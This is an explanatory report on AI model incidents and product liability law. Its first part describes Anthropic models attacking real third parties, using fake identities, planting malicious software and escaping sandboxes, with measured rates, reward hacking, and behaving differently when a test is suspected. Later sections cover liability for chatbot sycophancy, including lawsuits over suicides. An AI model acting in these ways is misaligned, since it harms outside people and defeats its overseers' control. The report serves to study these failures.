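Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed off as intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* goes further and calls the incidents an evaluation supply chain problem rather than four separate model failures, because the same partner built every environment. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* describes the tests' shared conditions as design decisions.

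The common supplier explains how all the models reached the internet, but not why they behaved so differently once there, or why Mythos 5 attacked real people in AISI's tests, where Irregular's mistake played no part.

The operational explanation fits the fourth incident best. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognized that the task was now impossible, and tried to end it, but a fault in Anthropic's harness blocked the exit command. The model tried to give up seven more times before and during its search for other targets, and eventually gained administrator access to an outside organization's machine. The model was still careless, since it almost never considered that the machine might not be part of the exercise. But it would probably have done no harm if the exit command had worked. Anthropic has examined this incident less thoroughly than the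 others and regards it as less worrying.

Permission to stop would also have helped the research model. When the researchers changed its instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, it did so in every rerun, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This result gives some support to OpenAI's plan to reward models for stopping safely when a task is broken.

### What the 82% measures

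Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful act in 82% of 150 runs of a new simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. A run counted if the model did at least one thing such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. An automated auditor invented the surroundings and tried to provoke bad behavior, so the rate is probably higher than a fixed test would give. The figure does not measure how often the model repeated the July incident or how often it does harm in ordinary use.

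Anthropic also tested the models on coding tasks that they could not finish without breaking out of a simulated sandbox. The results for eight models, in percent of runs, were as follows.

| Model | Severe harm in the security exercise | Attempted escape in the coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
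| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 clearly do better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasizes. In the security exercise, however, they do no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7, so the results show a return from one very bad model and not a steady improvement. The coding tasks do show a general decline. (Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to attempt an escape, but by its own figures that was Sonnet 4.6.)

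In the security exercise, every model that did severe harm had first written that something about the situation was fake. The models were right, so the results are hard to apply to real systems. A model that behaves badly only when it correctly identifies a simulation is less dangerous than one that calls everything a simulation.

When Anthropic replayed the real incidents with the newer models, the improvement was uneven. Opus 5 always backed off when it took over at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its attack. It almost never did when it took over after the research model had begun to attack its target's neighbors, although the older Opus 4.6 backed off there about 85% of the time. These replays covered a single turn and started from another model's actions, so they are a rough guide at best.

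### A training choice behind Mythos 5

Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Its August post had suggested that flawed training environments, which reward cheating or can't be solved honestly, were at least partly to blame. To test the idea, the company had trained a Claude model on 80 such environments. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, a model trained this way carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while the production models never did. This shows that rewarded cheating can produce a dangerous disposition. It is weaker evidence about Mythos 5, which was among the models that never carried out the simulated attack.

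Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 is a better lead. One version was trained on early "alignment environments", such as tasks with a legitimate obstacle where the only rewarded behavior was to accept failure. The company feared that these made the model lazy, so it left them out of the other version's training and also penalized that version for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic released this second version, which employees found much more usable. It had done slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal variation between training runs. The company now says it is reasonably confident that removing the environments was a mistake.

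Anthropic later resumed training from a point partway through Mythos 5's development, using a wider set of alignment environments. On a test that scores biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the resulting model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. OpenAI's explanations include no test of this kind. But Anthropic's experiment used only 12 scenarios and relied on an AI grader, and the company does not report how the new training affected the rate of harmful acts. Several older models scored worse than Mythos 5 for biased reasoning but did far less harm in the security exercise, so biased reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic also hasn't reported separately on the penalty for asking questions, which could plausibly have made the model less inclined to check what it was allowed to do.

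The choice resembles OpenAI's decision to release the flattering GPT-4o update, since both companies preferred the version that people liked using. Anthropic's warning signs were weaker, because its test results fell within the noise, whereas OpenAI's specialists had named the problem.

### Outside checks

METR agreed to investigate all four incidents. Its initial agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the incident period and interviews in which employees may share confidential information. METR appears not to have published its findings by early December 2026.

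METR has published other work on Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one section of the August report without any wider access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for the October assessment, so readers may also be unable to check some of the conclusions of the investigation of the incidents.

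So far, the closest thing to an outside check is AISI's study of its own incident. Järviniemi and colleagues also concluded that Mythos 5 had engaged in motivated reasoning, using a different run in a different environment. The two teams shared and discussed their findings, so their agreement is not fully independent. On October 23, the same day as the institute's report, Anthropic released *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which found that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the exercise's intended scope and affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", whereas its comment in August had been about the need for a conversation on testing.

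### Whether the new diagnosis made the models safer

In November 2026, Help Net Security reported Anthropic's results from a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the new Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The order of events doesn't support the conclusion that Anthropic fixed the problem once it had admitted that the problem was misalignment.

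Much of the improvement came before Anthropic's admission. When it published the September assessment, the company already had Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 to test, and Mythos 5.1 made no escape attempts in the coding tasks. Anthropic wrote that it had not closely tracked biased reasoning before this investigation, and it credits the decline to "independent training changes". It had started repairing its training environments well before it found the incidents. In February it undid three days of training on an earlier Mythos model after noticing reward hacking. In April it froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty.

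Mythos 5 is also a misleading baseline. It was so much worse than the models around it in the security exercise that almost any successor would probably have looked like progress, whatever Anthropic believed about the cause. The November test differs from the September ones, so the 3.1% can't simply be treated as the next point in a trend.

Newer models may also behave better partly because they recognize tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being evaluated. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict.

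The new diagnosis may well have contributed to Mythos 5.2's low rate. Anthropic says it has since added impossible security exercises to its pre-release tests and is expanding its alignment training, and either change could have helped. To show that they did, the company would have to identify what it changed in that model's training because of the September findings and measure how a version without those changes behaves.

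## Which defect category fits a model's behavior

Anthropic's security incidents and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face don't fit easily into product liability law, whatever caused them. That law covers harm from products that a company has sold or distributed. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) points out that a developer does neither when it runs a model internally, so the victims would normally have to sue for negligence and prove that the developer was careless.

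The three defect categories matter for models that have reached customers. But product liability typically covers physical injury and damage to property, so most people who received a flattering or garbled answer would have no claim. Those failures still show how the categories would apply if a similar failure led to an injury.

### Manufacturing defects and the intended design

Anthropic's compiler bug is the clearest example of a manufacturing defect. Anthropic meant its software to choose among the tokens that the model ranked highest, but on some requests the software dropped the top one. If a user asked about a medicine and got the wrong dose for that reason, the product would have departed from Anthropic's design. The user would not have to prove that Anthropic was careless, so its tests and code reviews would not be a defense.

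Under the Ledesma ruling, discussed in CALI's chapter, Texas requires a plaintiff to identify a specific departure from the design. A plaintiff could rely largely on Anthropic's published test code to do this. It would be harder to prove that the bug had affected this answer, since a server without the bug can also produce a wrong dose.

A manufacturing defect does not have to be rare. The old instructions that xAI's update added to Grok's prompt affected the whole public bot, but by xAI's account they weren't supposed to be there. They resemble a bad batch of steel that goes into every car a factory makes that month. Claude Code's lower default effort is different. Customers got the product that Anthropic had decided to give them, so anyone who objected would have to argue that the design was defective.

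Trained behavior is harder to classify because a neural network has no blueprint to compare it with. What counts as the intended design determines which defect category fits the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

| Intended design | Did the flattery depart from it? | Possible defect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec, which told the model not to be sycophantic | Yes, in every copy | Manufacturing |
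| The trained weights | No, every copy was identical | Design |
| The training process that OpenAI chose | No, as far as anyone has reported | Design |

An injured user could argue that the Model Spec is the model's design specification, because OpenAI published it as a description of how its models should behave and this model behaved otherwise. If a court agreed, the user could win without showing that OpenAI could have trained the model better. But a rule against sycophancy states a goal without the plan for reaching it that a blueprint would contain. Every carmaker intends its cars not to roll over. If that intention were the design, every rollover would be a manufacturing defect, and nobody would have to prove that a safer design, such as a wider car, was possible. The Texas court required a deviation from specifications partly to keep manufacturing-defect claims separate from design-defect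 claims.

Using the Model Spec would also penalize companies for setting high standards. Developers often write safety measures as outcomes to prevent, such as "do not encourage self-harm", so every failure departs from what they intended, however carefully they built the safeguard. A company with strict published rules would be liable whenever its model broke one, while a company that published no rules would avoid this liability.

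Treating the weights as the intended design has the opposite problem, because training could then never produce a manufacturing defect, even if an engineer accidentally reversed a reward and taught the model to do what the company wanted it to avoid. It is also hard to call the weights intended. Ramakrishnan describes pretraining as an automated search in which weights are "discovered rather than designed", and nobody at OpenAI chose the particular numbers that made GPT-4o flatter people.

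The developer's choices of training data, rewards and procedures are a better candidate for the design, much as a recipe is the design of a cake. An accidentally reversed reward would then be a manufacturing defect, even though it affects every copy of the model. GPT-4o's flattery would not be one, because OpenAI's software apparently applied the thumbs-up signal as intended. The drawback for an injured person is that only the developer's records can show whether the design was bad or the developer made a mistake in carrying out a good one.

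Random failures are also hard to classify. Suppose an agent deletes a live database once in 10,000 tasks. A plaintiff could argue that each run is a separate unit, like a soda bottle, and that this run had a manufacturing defect, like a bottle with a crack. The developer would reply that it deliberately built a system that picks its words at random, so occasional errors are part of the design. But a bottler also knows that its machinery will occasionally produce a cracked bottle, and it is still liable for the cracked ones.

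An engineer can check a bottle against a standard unrelated to injuries, such as the thickness of the glass. Most of a model's answers have no such standard, but an engineer can check whether the software drew them from the right probabilities. If it used the probabilities the model had assigned and the settings the developer had chosen, the answer did not depart from the design, and the plaintiff should argue that a design with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster is unsafe. If the software drew from the wrong probabilities, as it did because of the compiler bug, the answer was a defective unit.

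### Design defects and their alternatives

Most lawsuits over a disposition would therefore have to claim a design defect. Ramakrishnan quotes California's jury instruction for the risk–utility test, which lists the gravity and likelihood of the harm, the feasibility of a safer design at the time of manufacture, and that design's costs and disadvantages. Once the plaintiff has proved that the product's design was a substantial factor in the harm, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

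Suppose the agent that wrongly deletes data once in 10,000 tasks causes an average loss of $20,000 each time. The expected loss is $2 per task. A confirmation step that prevents 90% of these deletions saves $1.80 per task. If the step appears in one task out of 20 and takes 30 seconds of an engineer's time at $60 an hour, it costs 2.5 cents per task. These figures are invented, but if the real ones were similar, a jury could easily find the confirmation step worthwhile. The decision is harder when the safer design also makes the model perform worse.

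The Restatement puts more of the burden on plaintiffs, who must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Scholars disagree about how many courts require this. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, writes that courts have not widely adopted the requirement, though most use some form of risk–utility test. *Liability for Defective Product Designs*, an article by the Restatement's lead drafters, calls the requirement the strong majority rule.

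The consumer-expectations test doesn't require an alternative design, but about half the states have abandoned or restricted it, according to *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024). The test works well for crude failures, because jurors don't need an expert to tell them that a chatbot shouldn't congratulate someone for stopping their medication. Most people have no particular expectations about how an agent handles access tokens, so the test works badly there. Expectations can also fall, and a flattering chatbot would pass the test once everybody knows that chatbots flatter people.

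Bystanders have the most trouble meeting this test. Ramakrishnan cites a case in which someone turned fertilizer into a weapon and a victim sued the manufacturer. The court dismissed the claim because the victim could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. By the same reasoning, the subject of one of Grok's violent stories would have to show that Grok was less safe than the users who asked for the stories would expect.

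An earlier version of a model is the easiest alternative to prove. OpenAI had already released the March version of GPT-4o, known as GG, so it could hardly claim that GG was not feasible. But an alternative must also reduce the danger, and GG was sycophantic too. Against an even older version, OpenAI could legitimately argue that going back further would have lost improvements.

A different reward signal would address the cause more directly. But without a published comparison of GPT-4o with and without the thumbs-up signal, a plaintiff would need access to the company's training system or an expert's estimate. Anthropic's partly retrained version of Mythos 5 is the kind of evidence that would help, although Anthropic reported only the model's biased reasoning, not its rate of harmful acts.

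Prompts and filters are cheaper, and they can support a design claim if they would have reduced the risk and left the product useful. This is true even though an engineer might reasonably object that an instruction like OpenAI's ban on goblins hides a disposition without removing it. Replit's separation of test and live databases would count for the same reason, although it did not change the agent's tendency to ignore warnings.

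Under the federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff can't use a company's later repair to prove that a product was defective, but a court may admit the repair to prove that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that. OpenAI's rollback would add little, since the March version existed before the update and a plaintiff could cite that version without mentioning the rollback. The sycophancy score that OpenAI later used to train GPT-5 would be more useful and more contested. The plaintiff would have to show that OpenAI could have trained a model with such a score in April.

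Some failures don't fit a design claim even when the developer was clearly at fault. Ramakrishnan accepts that a system prompt can be part of a model's design, but argues that it makes little sense to treat inadequate testing or monitoring as a design flaw. The best-supported cause of the GPT-4o episode was OpenAI's decision to release the update despite its specialists' objections. In a design claim, jurors could judge that decision only indirectly, by asking whether a better model was available. Many states also allow a negligence claim alongside the design claim, which would let jurors judge the decision directly.

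### What a warning can do

A warning helps only if the person who reads it can act on it. PocketOS could have acted on a notice that the agent might delete live data and that customers should keep separate backups and limit its permissions. A notice that a chatbot tends to agree with its users is less helpful, because someone who is losing touch with reality would need good judgment to act on it, and flattery distorts that judgment. No warning to users could have protected the programmer whose project Mythos 5 attacked.

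Developers disclose many dispositions in system cards. OpenAI's August 2026 card, for example, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. That might be an adequate warning for a company building its own product on the model, but a teenager using ChatGPT is unlikely to see it. A plaintiff could still use the card as evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger.

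Sellers may also have to warn people after a sale. Sharkey cites section 10 of the Restatement, which supports such a duty when a seller knows or should know that its product poses a substantial risk of harm. A carmaker may struggle to find the current owner of an old car, but OpenAI can show people a message the next time they open ChatGPT. A company that can reach its users this easily would have little excuse for announcing a dangerous tendency only in a blog post.

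Even a good warning does not excuse a danger that the maker could reasonably have removed by changing the design. The Restatement treats defective design and inadequate warnings as separate defects, so a product with a good warning can still be defective in design. People forget warnings or click past them, but a safe default protects careless users too. Replit could have warned Lemkin prominently that his test and live databases were the same. Separating them was better, and it was clearly feasible, because developers could already do it by hand.

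### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

In all three categories, the plaintiff normally has to identify what was wrong with the product. But Section 3 of the Restatement lets a jury infer a defect from the incident itself if incidents of that kind ordinarily result from a defect and other causes don't fully explain this one.

This inference could be powerful in AI cases. A person harmed by Grok's posts on July 8 could argue that chatbots don't ordinarily praise Hitler unless something is wrong with them. xAI blamed old code and some commentators suspected the training, but xAI was responsible for both, so the jury would not have to choose between them. The inference would help less in a case like PocketOS, because the deletion alone doesn't show whose product was defective. The coding tool, the model and the hosting service came from different companies, and the customer had created the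 token.

Courts also limit the inference. Texas does not generally accept a malfunction as sufficient proof of a defect. On August 31, 2026, a federal appeals court refused the inference to a driver who said the airbags in her 2002 Ford Explorer had gone off by themselves. Writing for the court in *Coates v. Ford Motor Company*, Porter (2026) held that the rule did not apply because the car was still available to inspect, while acknowledging that other courts disagree. The driver's own expert had suggested taking apart the airbag controller, but nobody did.

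A model can arguably still be inspected as long as its developer keeps the weights. A court that followed Porter might therefore expect the plaintiff to get access to the model and have an expert rerun it, as investigators did with Mythos 5. If the developer had deleted the weights or could not reconstruct the prompt and server settings, the plaintiff would have a stronger case for the inference.

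People suing AI companies would have an easier time with Porter's other concern, that the problem might have arisen after the product left the manufacturer's control. The Explorer had left Ford's control 14 years before the crash and had since gone through three owners and several repairs. ChatGPT runs on servers that OpenAI controls, and a model's weights don't wear out.

A developer could also reply that the failure was a known risk. Faegre Drinker's *A Bridge Too Far* (2021) discusses rejecting the inference of a defect on that ground. Language models are well known for making things up, so one invented fact may not suggest that anything unusual went wrong. A system card could then help the company by showing that the behavior was an expected limitation.

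Ramakrishnan proposes a similar inference for negligence, which would also cover models that nobody has sold. If a model did something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or violated a clear expectation of safety, the case could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Mythos 5's attack on the programmer and the break-in at Hugging Face would probably both qualify. The developer could still argue to the jury that it had been careful. One reason for the proposal is that victims may struggle to find expert witnesses, since many people with the right knowledge have worked for AI companies or depend on them for access.

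Other scholars would define a defect by how a product performs, regardless of what its maker intended. Under one such test, a model is defective if it behaves more dangerously than consumers would expect after an adequate warning. This test avoids the problem with using the Model Spec, because people who know that a safeguard sometimes fails don't expect it to work every time.

UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* mentions a related debate over whether to judge AI systems by their average performance. Suppose human engineers wrongly delete data in one task out of 1,000 and an agent does so in one out of 10,000. Judged by its average, the agent is safer, so the owner of a deleted database would have no claim. That may be fair for a random error, but it is less fair for a disposition that is harmless to most users and dangerous to a few. A flattering chatbot could be very safe on average and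 still harm nearly everyone who asks it to confirm a delusion.

These proposals partly answer the objection that strict liability punishes companies for errors nobody could have avoided. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) argues against applying strict liability to all harms from AI. The objection is strongest when the Model Spec counts as the intended design, because then no amount of care would protect the developer. It is much weaker against design and warning claims, which mostly depend on what was reasonable. *Liability for Defective Product Designs* finds an "inherent contradiction" in applying a standard of fault to designs while calling the liability strict.

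### Services and speech

AI companies can also argue that none of these categories applies because their output is a service. American courts have traditionally exempted services, such as an accountant's advice, from strict liability. Ramakrishnan considers it unsettled whether AI models are products, although at least one federal trial court has treated a chatbot as one. Sharkey would ask whether a company sells the same thing to the public. By that standard ChatGPT is a product, while a model trained on one law firm's documents to imitate its work is closer to a service.

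The argument that output is speech is harder to answer. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, which Sharkey discusses, people became severely ill after eating mushrooms they had chosen using an encyclopedia. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though it accepted that an aeronautical chart is like a product. The argument has little force for an agent's command to delete a database, because the command does something instead of expressing an idea. It has more force for GPT-4o's flattery, which consisted entirely of words.

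Plaintiffs try to avoid this problem by attacking features such as guardrails and default settings, according to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026). Bexis (2025) describes a ruling that a chatbot's expressive output could not support a product claim, but that design features such as inadequate age verification could. A complaint about sycophancy concerns content if it targets a single reply, and design if it alleges that OpenAI rewarded flattery across thousands of conversations. The design complaint better describes what went wrong, but it requires evidence from far more than the plaintiff's own chats.

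Arguing that the model acted on its own is unlikely to work as a defense in California. K&L Gates reads AB 316, a state law about "autonomy" defenses, as part of a trend against letting companies escape liability simply by showing that the AI caused the harm.

### Europe's single test

The European Union has settled several of these questions in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products that first reach the market on or after December 9, 2026. Its single test for a defect is whether the product provides the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. A court considers all the circumstances together, including the product's design, its instructions and its ability to keep learning, so it would not have to decide whether GPT-4o's intended design was the Model Spec or the weights.

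The explanatory recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products*, adopted in 2024, confirm that software is a product even when supplied through the cloud. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect, and if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior, it remains liable for the harm that behavior causes. But the recitals exclude information from the definition of a product, so European companies may argue that a chatbot's bad advice is information, not a software malfunction.

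The directive makes defects easier to prove. Once a claimant shows that their claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely. The recitals give the example of having to explain the inner workings of an AI system to prove what caused the harm. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

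A court can take a recall or similar safety measure into account, but the release of a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. OpenAI would struggle to use that defense for GPT-4o, because its testers had noticed the flattery.

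PocketOS and Lemkin could not claim compensation under the directive, which covers only natural persons and excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes.

### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would create a federal right to sue AI developers. AIP's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* (2025), a page tracking the bill, lists no action after its introduction. Unlike the European directive, the bill covers purely financial losses. Its definition of a claimant is broad enough to include companies, but the section on who may sue lists only individuals, their representatives and attorneys general, so it is unclear whether a company like PocketOS could sue.

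The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, defines "design" to include the usual result of the intended development process, "including unexpected skills or behaviors". That comes close to treating the training process as the design and would make GPT-4o's flattery a design question. The definition also includes testing, which partly answers Ramakrishnan's concern that poor testing doesn't fit a design claim. The bill has no separate category for manufacturing defects. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill refers to development where traditional product liability law refers to manufacturing.

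Plaintiffs would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed unless the actual design was manifestly unreasonable, but they could also use an inference modeled closely on section 3 of the Restatement. Developers would not have to warn about open and obvious risks, but the bill presumes that a risk is not obvious to users under 18. Contract terms that waived users' rights or unreasonably limited the developer's liability would be unenforceable.

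The bill leaves the dispute over strict liability unresolved. One provision requires a plaintiff to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care with the design, while another makes the developer liable for an unreasonably dangerous "defective condition" even if it took all possible care. The bill does not define that term, so a court could apply the strict rule only to faults like Anthropic's compiler bug or extend it to a trained disposition like GPT-4o's flattery.

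## Lawsuits over chatbot behavior and agents

As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's behavior made it defective. Judges have dealt with preliminary questions, such as whether a chatbot is a product, and the best-known case ended in a settlement.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia filed that case in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). He had been using Character.AI, an app for talking with AI characters. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, which rehired both founders, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026).

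Garcia blamed the company's design choices, alleging that it had built the app to manipulate users like her son, partly through characters that claimed to be real people. Her product claims were for defective design and failure to warn. The company moved to dismiss the case, arguing that its chatbot was a service and that its output was speech that users have a right to receive. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the two sides argued about the law rather than about why the characters behaved as they did.

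On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to go ahead. She found that Garcia's claims concerned both content, such as characters' remarks about suicide, and the company's design choices, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Conway treated the app as a product only where the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

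Other courts had already made a similar distinction. The Dispatch reports that judges refused to treat the video game Mortal Kombat and the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons as products because the plaintiffs objected to the games' ideas. In suits against Lyft and Grindr, courts separated the apps' design from their expressive content and treated the design claims as product claims.

The line is hard to apply to a disposition such as flattery, which appears only in a chatbot's words but results from training choices. Conway also reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". Read broadly, that reasoning would cover nearly everything a chatbot writes, since all of its output depends on how the company built it.

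Conway let the company invoke its users' free-speech rights but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In July 2025 the court refused to certify the ruling for an early appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that Conway did dismiss a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

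Conway also kept Google in the case. Garcia alleged that Google's employees had raised concerns about the technology and that Google had decided in 2021 not to launch it. Conway found that these allegations made it plausible that Google knew the app was defective. The law professor Eric Goldman objects, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that a court can't consider at this stage what Google may have done afterwards to correct the problem. This is a fair reason not to read too much into the ruling, though early decisions normally have this limit.

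Garcia agreed to settle with all the defendants before anyone tested the allegations, according to ABC 17 News, which cited a court filing of January 7, 2026. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. Conway's ruling is one trial judge's view of what a plaintiff may allege, and other courts do not have to follow it.

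### Raine and the suits of November 2025

On August 26, 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Seven more suits followed on November 6. Four came from the families of Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joseph Ceccanti, who had also died by suicide. Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin brought the other three, alleging that ChatGPT had caused them to develop delusions.

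The lawyers for the November plaintiffs summarize all eight cases in a memorandum included in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Every plaintiff claims defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence, and none claims a manufacturing defect. The plaintiffs attribute the harm to "deliberate design choices", but they allege several kinds of cause.

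| What the plaintiffs allege | Kind of cause | Legal claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT was unusually sycophantic and affirmed users' emotions | Disposition resulting from training | Design |
| Its memory stored intimate personal details | Design choice | Design |
| It imitated human empathy and pushed users to keep talking | Design choice, perhaps also a disposition | Design |
| OpenAI did too little safety testing | Management decision | Negligence, and indirectly design |
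| OpenAI did not tell users and parents about known hazards | Management decision | Warning |

Under the consumer-expectations test, the Raines argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Anderson Kill writes that they also argue that its design and "reinforcement mechanisms" made the outcome reasonably foreseeable. The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into a week to launch the model before a Google event.

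The families of Shamblin, Lacey, Enneking and Ceccanti also claim negligence per se, which treats breaking a safety statute as carelessness. They rely on California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. This is ambitious, because the law was written for people and "deliberately" is hard to apply to a model. The claim resembles the inference of negligence that Ramakrishnan proposes.

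OpenAI's public explanation of the flattering GPT-4o update is of limited use to these plaintiffs because of the dates. Adam Raine died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before OpenAI finished releasing that update. The version in use when he died was probably the one from late March, which employees also described to the New York Times as sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days, so it can't account for much of the harm in the other cases either. Shamblin's parents blame ChatGPT's earlier upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

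The plaintiffs therefore need evidence that GPT-4o was dangerously sycophantic for months, not just for a few days in April. Their lawyers write that all eight cases involve the same version of ChatGPT. That is true if "version" means GPT-4o, but OpenAI changed the model's weights several times, and an expert would have to find out which weights each person used.

### OpenAI's answers

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. In its formal answer to the complaint in November 2025, OpenAI emphasized the user rather than the model. It denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death and argued that any harm resulted at least partly from his misuse of the product. Its terms of use barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred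 anyone from getting around its safeguards. OpenAI also wrote that he had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Both explanations can be true, but they suggest different repairs, and misuse is the weaker defense to a design claim because product makers generally have to allow for misuse they can foresee. It is easy to foresee that a teenager will ignore the terms of use and talk to a chatbot about his distress, and a rule against doing so suggests that the company had thought of it.

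The argument about causation is stronger. A suicide seldom has a single cause, and a transcript can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. But the Raines do not have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause, just that its design was a substantial factor. The 100 referrals help OpenAI show that the model usually directed him toward help, though they also suggest that it repeatedly detected signs of danger and that the conversations continued anyway.

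Experts could test part of this by replaying the conversations. Suppose, hypothetically, that they resume a plaintiff's chats from 1,000 points and get a dangerous reply at 60 of them with ChatGPT's memory on and at 20 with it off. Then 40 of the 60 dangerous replies, or 67%, would not have occurred without memory, so the plaintiff could argue that memory was more likely than not responsible for any one of the 60. If the counts were 25 and 20, the share would be only 20%. The jury would still have to decide whether such a reply contributed to the death. The experiment could matter a good deal because OpenAI has said it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy.

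The National Law Review article raises a different possible defense, that design law may not suit language models because no programmer wrote the behavior in question. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in April 2025 that nobody can explain in any detail why a generative AI system chooses one word over another. This defense is weaker than it sounds, because a plaintiff has to show that a different design would have been safer, and can do that by running two versions on the same conversations, even if nobody understands how either one works. In any case, engineers deliberately built the memory feature.

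OpenAI's most important argument is that ChatGPT is a service. Its court filings call ChatGPT "a software-based service". If the judge agrees, the strict liability claims will probably fail, whatever made the model behave as it did, but the negligence claims could continue. Calling ChatGPT a service may also invite other kinds of lawsuit. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI over someone's use of ChatGPT to conduct their own litigation. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* explains that Nippon Life treats OpenAI as a provider of professional services and alleges that the chatbot practiced law without a license.

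California precedent doesn't settle whether a chatbot is a product. In 2023 a state judge dismissed a negligent-design claim against Meta, reasoning that Facebook is more like a service than a product. The same year, a federal judge in California examined social media platforms feature by feature. The federal judge's approach suits the ChatGPT plaintiffs, who have organized their complaints around features.

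### Where the cases stand

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that one judge handle Raine, the seven November suits and four others together. OpenAI supported the move, and the Raines opposed it. Murphy also paused the cases until the courts had assigned that judge, which stopped further argument over whether the complaints were legally sufficient.

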